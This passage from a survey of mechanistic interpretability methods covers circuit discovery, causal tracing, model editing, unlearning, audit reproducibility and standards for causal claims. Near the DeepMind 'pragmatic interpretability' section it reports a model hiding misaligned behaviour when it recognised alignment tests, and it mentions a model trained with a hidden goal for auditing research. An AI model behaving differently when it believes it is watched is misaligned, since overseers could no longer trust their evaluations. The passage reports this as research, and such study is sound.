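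Requiring only that new activations be close to normal ones would not block the theorem. If a small change in an activation has only a small effect on the output scores, then every activation with a clear answer has unused neighbours with the same answer. In the XOR example, the map could send a pair that needs output 1 to a point right next to the normal activation for $(0,1)$. A stronger test would check whether the new activation resembles the one the base input would produce if only the chosen variable were different. This requires an input that differs from the base input only in that variable, which may not exist for every variable.

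Some researchers combine several checks. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses linear directions and reports only how far they outperform random directions and a simple swap that doesn't target the mechanism. It also tests whether a direction carries over to other types of examples and whether separate directions control separate abilities. An overfitted map is less likely to pass these last two tests, because it wasn't trained on them.

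### Untrained networks as a control

The earlier example of pruning a random network into a working circuit suggests that the problem extends beyond DAS. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon to show that testing many locations without correcting for chance can produce apparent brain activity. The paper proposes comparing each finding with the results of the same method on randomised networks. If training made no difference to the score, a trained network would score higher than all of 19 randomised networks with a probability of 1 in 20.

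A comparison with random networks can't distinguish between explanations that both depend on training. If training produced the two copying neurons in the earlier network $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, the circuits $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$ would outperform the random networks by the same margin.

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. Researchers often score the features automatically, by asking a language model to describe each one and then checking how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that such scores don't separate trained transformers from random ones. A random network can pass on structure already in the text, so a feature may be easy to describe even if the model learned nothing.

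Other methods do show a difference between trained and random models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in individual coordinates of three language models and repeated the search on versions with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68. Of the 175 features tested, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in two of the random models, and 11 reached it in the third, a random version of Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input tokens that remain even when the weights are random.

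The choice of control also matters. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations and compares each one with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. A finding counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the results from these controls. Shuffling a concept's values across points in space and time, a more common control, was useless here because it destroys the concept's smoothness. Every smooth concept passed easily, even though a random network also computes many smooth functions.

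## Editing and auditing as tests of a located mechanism

Researchers who know where a model carries out a behaviour should be able to use that knowledge. An engineer could correct a false answer by changing the weights that produce it, and a company could explain to a regulator how its system reaches decisions. Both uses also test the claim that the behaviour has been located. Editing has turned out to be a weak test, because edits often succeed in places with no special connection to the behaviour. An audit is a stricter test, because two analysts who study the same model should reach the same conclusion.

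### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Causal tracing is a version of the denoising test. A researcher runs the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of", saves the activations, and runs it again after adding random noise to the vectors for the subject. In an example that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but copies in the saved activation $v$ from one layer and token position. The tracing effect is the recovery in probability:

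$$p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy subject},\, v) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy subject}).$$

A large effect suggests that $v$ carried information about the fact. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. On average, early MLP layers showed the largest effects.

ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, therefore changes one MLP block in an early-to-middle layer. It treats the block's output matrix $W$ as a memory. The block's neuron activations on the subject are a key $k$, and the block adds the value $Wk$ to the residual stream. The smallest change that makes this key return a new value $v^*$ is

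$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Suppose that $W$ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, the key is $(1,0)$ and the new value is $(0,1)$. The formula gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, and the perpendicular key $(0,1)$ still returns the same value. But the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, which belongs to a similar subject, now returns $(0, 1.4)$ instead of $(0.8, 0.6)$. ROME adjusts the update using statistics about other subjects to limit such side effects.

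The formula does not require $W$ to have stored the old fact, so the edit works wherever a new value can influence the output strongly enough.

### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the maximum possible increase. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

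ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the finding also held in harder comparisons, where Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to force the right answer from a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same set-up as causal tracing.

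They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. As a simple example, if $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ in the earlier model $y = abx$, doubling either weight changes the output from $6x$ to $12x$.

Causal tracing measures which activations carry information about a fact, while editing measures where a change can alter the answer, so it is a mistake to use one as a check on the other. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

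### Edits at random attention heads

Researchers often infer a mechanism's location from the success of an edit there. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* using inference-time intervention (ITI). ITI trains a linear probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the heads with the best probes, and adds a vector to their outputs that points from false answers towards true ones. Editing the 16 selected heads of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

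The selected heads may look special only because ITI calculates its edits from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore used fine-tuning to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. At the 16 selected heads, the best edits worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. At 16 random heads, they often worked just as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, they found five that were each enough alone, none with a high probe accuracy.

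Each edit wrote through a single head, but the edit's strength could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. The fine-tuned edit may have picked up information about truthfulness from the other heads and sent it through the chosen one. Although the experiment therefore doesn't show that every head carries this information, it does show that a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited head carries it, at least for one concept in one model.

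### Whether unlearned facts come back

An edit can hide an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. Suppose a stored fact adds 10 to the logit of the right answer. Unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, could produce the same output by eliminating that contribution or by training a later component to subtract 10. But if a differently worded question doesn't trigger the subtraction, or further training weakens it, the answer returns. Editing the right location might therefore matter more for removing knowledge permanently than for changing one answer.

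Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguishing methods that rank components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, from methods that look for an intermediate step. They trained probes on each layer for facts about which sport an athlete plays, and selected the MLP blocks where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. These blocks seem to look up the sport, which later components seem to extract and turn into an answer.

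They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the selected components. When the question was changed to multiple choice, edits to the lookup blocks carried over far better than edits at other locations. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This retraining recovered up to 63% of the overwritten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks.

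Guo and colleagues' relearning result comes from only one of their tasks. On the others, relearning was either too easy or too hard after every kind of edit to allow a comparison. When they edited all the athletes in a sport at once, most locations did about equally well. They also agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model, but they defend a different way of finding the location.

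Other comparisons don't control for the number of weights changed. *CLUE* (2025) reports that unlearning methods that first locate neurons preserve a model's other abilities better than methods based on ordinary fine-tuning. That could be because the locating methods change the right weights, or just because they change fewer. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare these edits with edits to equally many weights elsewhere in the model.

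### Facts planted in known weights

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlearning works better when it targets the place where facts are stored. The researchers trained two language models on facts about fictitious authors. They let the facts they would later remove change only a random 10% of the vectors that the MLP blocks write to the residual stream, so they knew where those facts were. They then unlearned the facts by changing either those vectors or, as a control, an equally large random set elsewhere. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of success, none of the 16 comparisons showed a reliable difference. Even when they trained each set to reproduce the layer outputs of a model that had never seen the facts, the random set matched those outputs about as well as the original vectors did.

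Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result with *LACUNA*, a test that plants personal details of invented people in chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They measured precision as the probability that a random weight from the storage region shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight outside it. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, while a simple method given the location of the storage region scored 0.915. The simple method also removed the addresses most effectively, and it led to the fewest leaks after the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked for each address repeatedly. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, one of the existing methods resisted this attack equally well.

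Two differences in design may explain why location mattered in one study and not in the other. Boglioni and colleagues put the details to be forgotten and the details to be kept in separate weights, so changing only the weights that hold the first group protects the second. In Lee and colleagues' models, the facts to be kept could occupy any weights, including the target region. Boglioni and colleagues also tried to bring the forgotten details back, while Lee and colleagues' main comparison measures only how well the models forget and retain. But the main comparison in *LACUNA* doesn't isolate the effect of location, because it compares the informed method with methods that have other training objectives, rather than with the same objective applied to random weights.

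Separation seems to help unlearning even when the method has no information about location. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on Wikipedia. They let biology articles update only a small set of weights for a share of training that varied by model, from none to all of it. They then applied three standard unlearning methods. For the same increase in loss on biology, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to other topics in the most separated models. The third reduced the damage by a factor of only about 1.3, with overlapping error ranges. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training procedure may have changed more than the separation.

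These experiments suggest that locating the target knowledge is most useful when the model stores it separately from everything else. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this separation, and Boglioni and colleagues note that memory may not be very local in models trained this way. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore treats evidence about location as one input in choosing which weights to update.

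### An audit of circuit claims

A regulator who reads an explanation of a model needs to know whether another competent analyst would have given the same one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for circuits, with the European Union's AI Act in mind. As Mahale quotes the Act, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". People subject to certain automated decisions also have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the annex or the article that contain these passages. The main requirements for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The quoted passages don't mention circuits, so using circuits as evidence is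 a proposal, not a legal requirement.

Mahale planned 18,480 ways to search for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and registered the plan before the main run. They varied the discovery objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed, using only options from published work. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 analyses. In 7,561 of them, some circuit met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

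The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different claims. If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses lead to claim $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten analyses give "early" five times, "late" three times and "middle" twice. They form 45 pairs, of which $10 + 3 + 1 = 14$ agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is $31/45$, or 69%. With nine equally common claims and many analyses, the flip rate would be about 89%.

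The flip rate in Mahale's experiment was 73.2%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced the flip rate to 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice left it above 70%.

### How much of the disagreement comes from size

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. For example, if ten analyses found small circuits in late layers and ten found large circuits in early layers, 100 of the 190 pairs would disagree, a flip rate of 53%. Among pairs with circuits of the same size, none would disagree.

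Mahale made this correction by comparing circuits with equal numbers of edges and dropping size from the claim. The flip rate fell to 27.1%. This is a more reasonable estimate of how often analysts would disagree about location, but it averages over very different cases. The table shows flip rates for five of the ten sizes, using the original claims.

| Edges in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, found circuits | Flip rate, random edges |
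|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

About nine in ten of the same-size pairs involve circuits of either 10 or 10,000 edges, so the overall figure is mostly an average of a high flip rate and zero. A grid with more medium-sized circuits would have given a higher overall figure.

With size fixed, the found circuits were more stable than random sets of edges, at 27.5% compared with 42.3% for the original claims. This advantage comes entirely from circuits with at most 200 edges. Larger random sets agree because they touch almost every component, so they produce the same claim whichever edges they contain. Agreement about a very large circuit is uninformative for the same reason.

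### Interchangeable circuits and unrelated errors

Different circuits might still do the same thing, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found in Pythia models. If so, an auditor could ignore many of their structural differences. Mahale checked this by comparing which prompts the circuits got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

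That doesn't contradict the Pythia result, because the studies varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the words in a copying task and kept the main search procedure the same. Mahale used only the IOI task and changed the procedure, including what counted as a good circuit. More than half of the surviving analyses used comprehensiveness, a metric on which a circuit scores well if removing it damages the model's performance. A circuit can score well on that metric without being able to perform the task alone.

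Many of Mahale's circuits apparently couldn't do the task. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and 51% is close to guessing between two names. Two circuits that guess independently will have a kappa near zero, whatever mechanism the full model uses.

Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. But among accurate circuits, kappa depends on a few errors. If two circuits each fail on 5 of 100 prompts and never on the same one, they agree on 90 prompts, yet kappa is −0.05. They could share a mechanism and still fail on different prompts because each circuit is missing different edges. A low kappa therefore shows that the circuits' errors are unrelated, but it doesn't show that the circuits work in different ways.

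A fairer comparison would keep only circuits that perform the task well, run them all with the same ablation, and test whether edges specific to one circuit also help the others. Without that comparison, Mahale's results show that circuit claims depend heavily on the analyst's choices, but they don't show how many mechanisms underlie those claims. They also cover only one model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

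## Proposals for what an interpretability claim should state

Mahale could assemble thousands of reasonable analyses because the field has not agreed on when a circuit search has found the mechanism. Papers seldom discuss this question openly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked in published work for identification assumptions, which are the conditions that a causal conclusion depends on.

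One coder first searched the main text of ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing for identification assumptions. None of the papers had a section devoted to these assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four didn't state any. Two coders then independently classified 30 papers, and neither found a dedicated section in any of them.

The larger sample is limited evidence about whether papers state their assumptions, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, topic, venue and year, and an abstract would rarely reveal a section on assumptions. The result suggests that authors don't state their assumptions in the abstract, where readers look first. The smaller audit is better evidence about the main text, but Lin and Liu picked its papers deliberately, so it can't show how common the omission is.

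The coders also disagreed on the finer judgements. Cohen's kappa was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract, 0.52 for whether the paper tested its assumptions, and only 0.26 for how fully it disclosed them.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers report a validation score as if it identified a mechanism. The score measures what happened in an experiment, but identifying a mechanism also requires a reason why that result supports this mechanism and no other. In the earlier network $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, the circuit $\{h_1\}$ has perfect faithfulness. To conclude that $h_1$ is the mechanism, one must also assume that no other part could do the same job, but $h_2$ can.

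| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes | The change didn't pass through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with sparse autoencoder features | Behaviour changes | The features are the model's own basic units |
| Distributed alignment search | High interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real alignment |
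| Probing with ablation | The ablation has an effect, or none | The concept is stored in one place, and the ablation removed all of it |

By the coders' count, between 19 and 26 of the 30 abstracts made this substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

One proposal is that researchers state whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the mechanism, and list their assumptions. They should test each core assumption, estimate how much violating it would matter, or say what finding would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

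For the IOI circuit, one listed assumption would be that the circuit contains every pathway for the task. Lin and Liu recorded no test of assumptions in the IOI paper, but Wang and colleagues did test whether their circuit was complete, and reported sets of heads for which it clearly wasn't. A reader could learn more from that experiment than from a formal list, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that a compulsory section could become boilerplate.

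Disclosure also can't resolve every ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates non-identifiability from a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim. Researchers can fix a mismatch by rewording the claim, for example if they showed that a probe can read a concept from a layer but wrote that the model uses the concept. But rewording can't determine which circuit to report when two fit equally well, and researchers disagree about what to do in that case.

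### Accepting any explanation that works

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. For example, an engineer who wants to silence the two-neuron network only needs to know that ablating both neurons works.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved towards this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which explains that the team has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a safety goal, chooses a measurable "proxy task" that tracks progress towards that goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

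The team's best argument comes from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Those scores improved, but nobody knew what an improvement meant. The team learned more when it predicted that probes built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

The leading example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda notes that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

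The experiment revealed a problem with the tests without fully explaining the model. But for the 8% figure to describe how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, the vector must have carried nothing else of importance. If the vector also contributed to good behaviour in general, subtracting it would raise the rate for a different reason. An auditor who wants to use the number has to rule that out, which is an identification problem.

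Joshi and colleagues make this objection more generally, arguing that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. In the earlier model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where an object's shape and its background always agree in the training data, "it uses shape" and "it uses background" predict equally well on that data. Someone who plans to use the model on new backgrounds can't treat them as interchangeable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example about gender in machine translation. The model may use a person's profession as a proxy, or it may use gender directly. Both explanations are reproducible, and only their predictions about unfamiliar inputs can show which one should guide a correction.

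DeepMind's team accepts part of this. In its post, the team warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and it allows proxy tasks that test understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to discover it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more pessimistic and argues that task scores will crowd out understanding, because only methods that beat simpler baselines will survive.

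### Asking more of an explanation

Another option is to reject more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy applies only part of the theory of causal abstraction. The full theory requires an explanation to account for all of the network's lower-level states. A researcher who leaves out a component should have causal evidence to justify the omission.

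This requirement works well for the two copying neurons. As in Hadad and colleagues' stricter test, an explanation has to describe both neurons, which makes it more complete than an explanation that describes only one.

This requirement is much harder to meet in a language model. The IOI circuit leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Researchers could test the omitted heads one at a time, or in all 6,903 pairs, but they could not test all of the roughly $3 \times 10^{35}$ subsets, and some heads matter only after others have been removed.

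The complete network also passes any test of this kind, since it leaves nothing out. A useful criterion therefore has to reward simplicity too, but explanations can then tie again. Méloux and colleagues question whether an entirely different explanation should be dismissed because it has one more node. In their experiments, preferring sparse explanations still left more than one candidate.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

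A researcher can limit a claim to what all the explanations that fit the evidence have in common, instead of choosing one of them. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the estimand (the quantity being estimated), the interventions the study allows, and the remaining equivalence class (the explanations that can't be distinguished using those interventions). They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to sort estimands by the evidence they need, and illustrate this with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

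At the level of association, a researcher records a representation $h$ on many prompts and checks whether it helps predict refusal $y$:

$$p(y \mid h) \ne p(y).$$

A positive result supports the claim that refusal can be read from this layer. It doesn't show that the layer produces refusal, since an earlier layer could influence both this layer's activations and the refusal.

At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the representation with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares

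$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h)) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y).$$

The "do" marks a value the experimenter set. If the probabilities differ, changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model.

A claim at the counterfactual level is about a single run. For example, if the model complied with a harmful prompt $x_0$, the claim is about which value $\tilde h$ of $h$ would have made the output $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ a refusal.

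Joshi and colleagues may be too pessimistic about neural networks when they call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Deciding what else to hold fixed is harder, as Joshi and colleagues also stress. The measured effect of the IOI name movers, for example, depended on whether the backup heads could respond, so a paper that reports such an effect should say whether they could.

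Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often the wording was stronger than the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, compared the level of each paper's method with the level its language suggested. The language was stronger than the method in 53.5% of the claims the model could score. A typical case was a patching experiment described as finding "the circuit".

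This figure measures possible misreadings, not false findings. The codebook treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read something. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. Seven AI models that repeated the classification agreed moderately, with a score of 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

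### Claims that hold across an equivalence class

Even at the right level, several explanations may fit. How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on how the explanation will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the subspace that contains a concept. Ambiguity doesn't undermine a claim about a subspace if every explanation that fits contains the same subspace, even if the directions within it differ.

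The weakness of this approach is that it requires knowing the class. Proofs about representations describe the class exactly, but only under assumptions that are hard to check in a language model. A search finds only examples from the class. The 20 IOI circuits from the penalised search shared 11 edges, but another circuit might lack some of them. Claiming that these edges appear in all the circuits found is therefore weaker than claiming that every faithful circuit needs them.

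Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares two mechanisms without choosing a description of either. Its definition of equivalence covers every network that implements an interpretation. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They alter components of a model that lie outside its circuit for the task, and treat the result as another implementation of the same interpretation.

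They then check whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, either outcome should be equally likely. Let $f$ be the share of comparisons in which a model's own variant is closer. The score, which they call congruity, is

$$1 - |2f - 1|.$$

Congruity equals 1 when $f = 0.5$ and 0 when $f = 1$. If the model's own variant is closer in 70% of comparisons, congruity is 0.6.

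Sun and Toneva tested this on the IOI task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, while Pythia models of different sizes share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small model shares its interpretation with a large one, researchers could study the small model and apply the results to the large one.

But GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, so their representations could differ even if they use the same mechanism for IOI. The earlier tests on hand-built transformers are better controlled in this respect, because Sun and Toneva knew which algorithm each network ran. Intermediate congruity scores are also hard to interpret. For example, GPT-2's general next-token prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its part-of-speech labelling, slightly above the average of 0.43 between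 different sorting algorithms.

Sun and Toneva's method does not require researchers to name the algorithm, but they must first locate a circuit that implements it so that they know which components they can safely alter. If the model has several sufficient circuits, altering everything outside one of them may destroy another.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Hu and colleagues put less weight on any single criterion. They recommend asking in turn whether information is present, whether the network uses it, what each component does with it, how the components depend on each other, and what stays the same in other networks or conditions. Depending on the answers, the researcher may have to start again with a different unit of study.

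Their examples from neuroscience show how one kind of evidence can correct another. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to it recover. The immediate disruption alone suggests that song depends on the region, but the recovery suggests that silencing it also disturbed circuits further along.

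The name movers in the IOI circuit show why combining several kinds of evidence helps. The original ablation alone suggests that they hardly matter. Together with their attention patterns, the separate copying test and the experiment that held the backup heads fixed, it supports a specific role that none of these results establishes alone.

Agreement between tests is weaker evidence when the tests share a weakness. In the networks that multiply permutations, interventions supported the coset explanation even for a network that explanation couldn't describe. More interventions of the same kind would have raised confidence without providing new information. If a symmetry exchanges two explanations, as with the copying neurons, both will pass every test that treats them alike. Hu and colleagues also don't say how to weigh conflicting results, so two careful researchers could follow their advice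 and reach different conclusions.

### Rival explanations and equivalent descriptions

All these proposals depend on what counts as a real conflict between two explanations. Philosophers of science discuss this as underdetermination, in which incompatible theories fit all the available evidence. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions.

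Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$. The Lagrangian version describes it by its position $x$ and velocity $v$, using kinetic minus potential energy:

$$L = \tfrac12 mv^2 - \tfrac12 kx^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

This gives $m\,dv/dt = -kx$. The Hamiltonian version uses position and momentum $p$, and adds the energies:

$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 kx^2, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -kx.$$

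Substituting $p = mv$ turns the second set of equations into the first. One can regard the theories as rivals about what is fundamental, or as one theory in two notations. Structuralists, whose view Joshi and colleagues favour, hold that scientists discover relations that stay the same under such translations, much as a shape is the same whether described in Cartesian or polar coordinates.

A translation of this kind is a useful test of whether two explanations of a network are equivalent, provided that it preserves the results of interventions as well as the outputs. By this test, the alternative labels for a single neuron in the XOR network describe the same thing, but the two XOR algorithms are competing explanations because they predict different results for swaps.

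Disputes about what a feature means are harder. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) expresses the difficulty in one equation. If $o$ is everything researchers observe and $z$ is something they don't, any rule $q$ that relates the two gives a joint distribution

$$p_q(o,z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o).$$

Summing over $z$ returns $p(o)$ under every rule, so the observations can't favour one rule over another. Suppose a direction in a model's activations is active on honest statements, and every honest statement in the data is also formal. A rule that labels the direction "honesty" and one that labels it "formality" both fit perfectly. More data of the same kind won't decide between them, but a few honest, informal statements might, because the two labels conflict on those cases.

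Explanations can differ without competing. Explanatory pluralists hold that one phenomenon can have several good explanations that serve different purposes or simplify it in different ways. For example, the Clock and the Pizza count as one mechanism or two depending on the question. If a paper reports "the algorithm for modular addition" without stating which question it answers, readers can't tell whether a second paper contradicts it.
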